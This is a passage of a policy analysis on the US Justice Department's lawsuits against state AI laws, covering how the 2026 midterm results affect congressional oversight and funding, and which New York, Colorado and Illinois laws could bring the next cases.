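On the day it released the AI guidance, the Department of Justice announced a second lawsuit against Illinois over in-state college tuition for immigrants who are in the country illegally. It had also recently won a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement operations. The department was clearly willing to sue these two states, which are among the three with laws on frontier developers, but in those disputes it had a federal statute or its own operations to defend.

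A shortage of lawyers may be another reason. Mass firings and resignations had depleted the department's workforce by August, according to the Associated Press report *Blanche seeks to rally a depleted Justice Department workforce in first speech* (Richer, 2026). Joining a case that a company has already prepared takes less work than building one. But the department still sued states over immigration, so the lack of a strong federal claim is probably the more important reason.

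### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The clearest change for the Justice Department is in oversight, because committee majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. On July 1, every Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee signed a letter pressing Blanche about dozens of requests that the department had ignored or not answered sufficiently, according to Senator Whitehouse's office (2026). As the minority, they could do little more than repeat the requests.

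They could use those powers to find out who prepared the Colorado filing, how many lawyers have worked on state AI laws, and whether anyone at the department discussed the cases with xAI before joining them. They could also ask the Commerce Department why it never published its list of onerous state laws.

Answers might take a long time because the administration can claim that internal legal advice is privileged, and the Justice Department itself decides whether to prosecute an official who defies a subpoena. House Democrats subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021.

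Congress could also use its control of federal spending. Bondi's memo gave the Task Force no budget of its own to cut, so legislators would have to forbid the department to spend any money on challenging state AI laws. Congress did something similar in 2014, when it barred the department from using its funds to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Trump could veto a spending bill that contained a ban on AI cases, but he would risk a government shutdown.

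The elections make a broad preemption statute less likely. From January, a bill like the June draft of the Great American AI Act would need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote. Some Democrats have been willing to negotiate, including Lori Trahan, who wrote that draft with a Republican. But two weeks after the elections she called for letting stricter state laws stand.

A federal law that set minimum safety rules and let states go further would leave the department worse off than no law. The department can now argue that Congress has not settled the question, but a statute that expressly preserved state rules would settle it against the department for every law the statute covered. Trump would probably veto such a bill, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

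The elections do not affect the order, which remains in force until Trump or a later president withdraws it, a court blocks it, or Congress passes a law that overrides it. Blanche and Woodward keep their jobs, and the department can file new cases without asking Congress. The results do not change the pending lawsuits either, since xAI can continue them with or without the federal government.

### Laws that could bring the next cases

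At least two important state AI laws take effect on January 1, 2027: New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier AI developers, and Colorado's SB 26-189, which covers automated decisions.

New York's law is the more important test of the order, because it applies to the most advanced models and two House Republicans have already asked the administration to target it. Until now, a judge could have dismissed a challenge as premature. That objection mostly disappears once developers have to comply.

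The department would still need either a company's lawsuit to join or a claim of its own. A developer's best argument would probably be that New York is compelling it to speak, and the department has no automatic right to intervene in a free-speech case. The department could file a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota. New York would be helped by a 2009 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. The court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures and upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. That decision doesn't guarantee that New York would win, because a safety framework involves more judgment than a calorie count.

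The department is already a party to xAI's Colorado lawsuit, which is still open. But the state's new law, SB 26-189, contains neither of the provisions the department attacked in April. The FTC has objected that the new law's liability rules still pressure developers to change their models' outputs. If the department wants to stay in the case, it could try to base a preemption claim on that objection, which would be its first such claim against a state AI law.

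Illinois's law on frontier developers is another possible target because it requires yearly outside audits. If auditors have access to a developer's internal documents, the developer could have a property or trade-secret claim that it would not have against a law requiring only a published plan. But that claim would belong to the developer, so the department would again have to either wait for a company to sue or find a separate injury to the United States.
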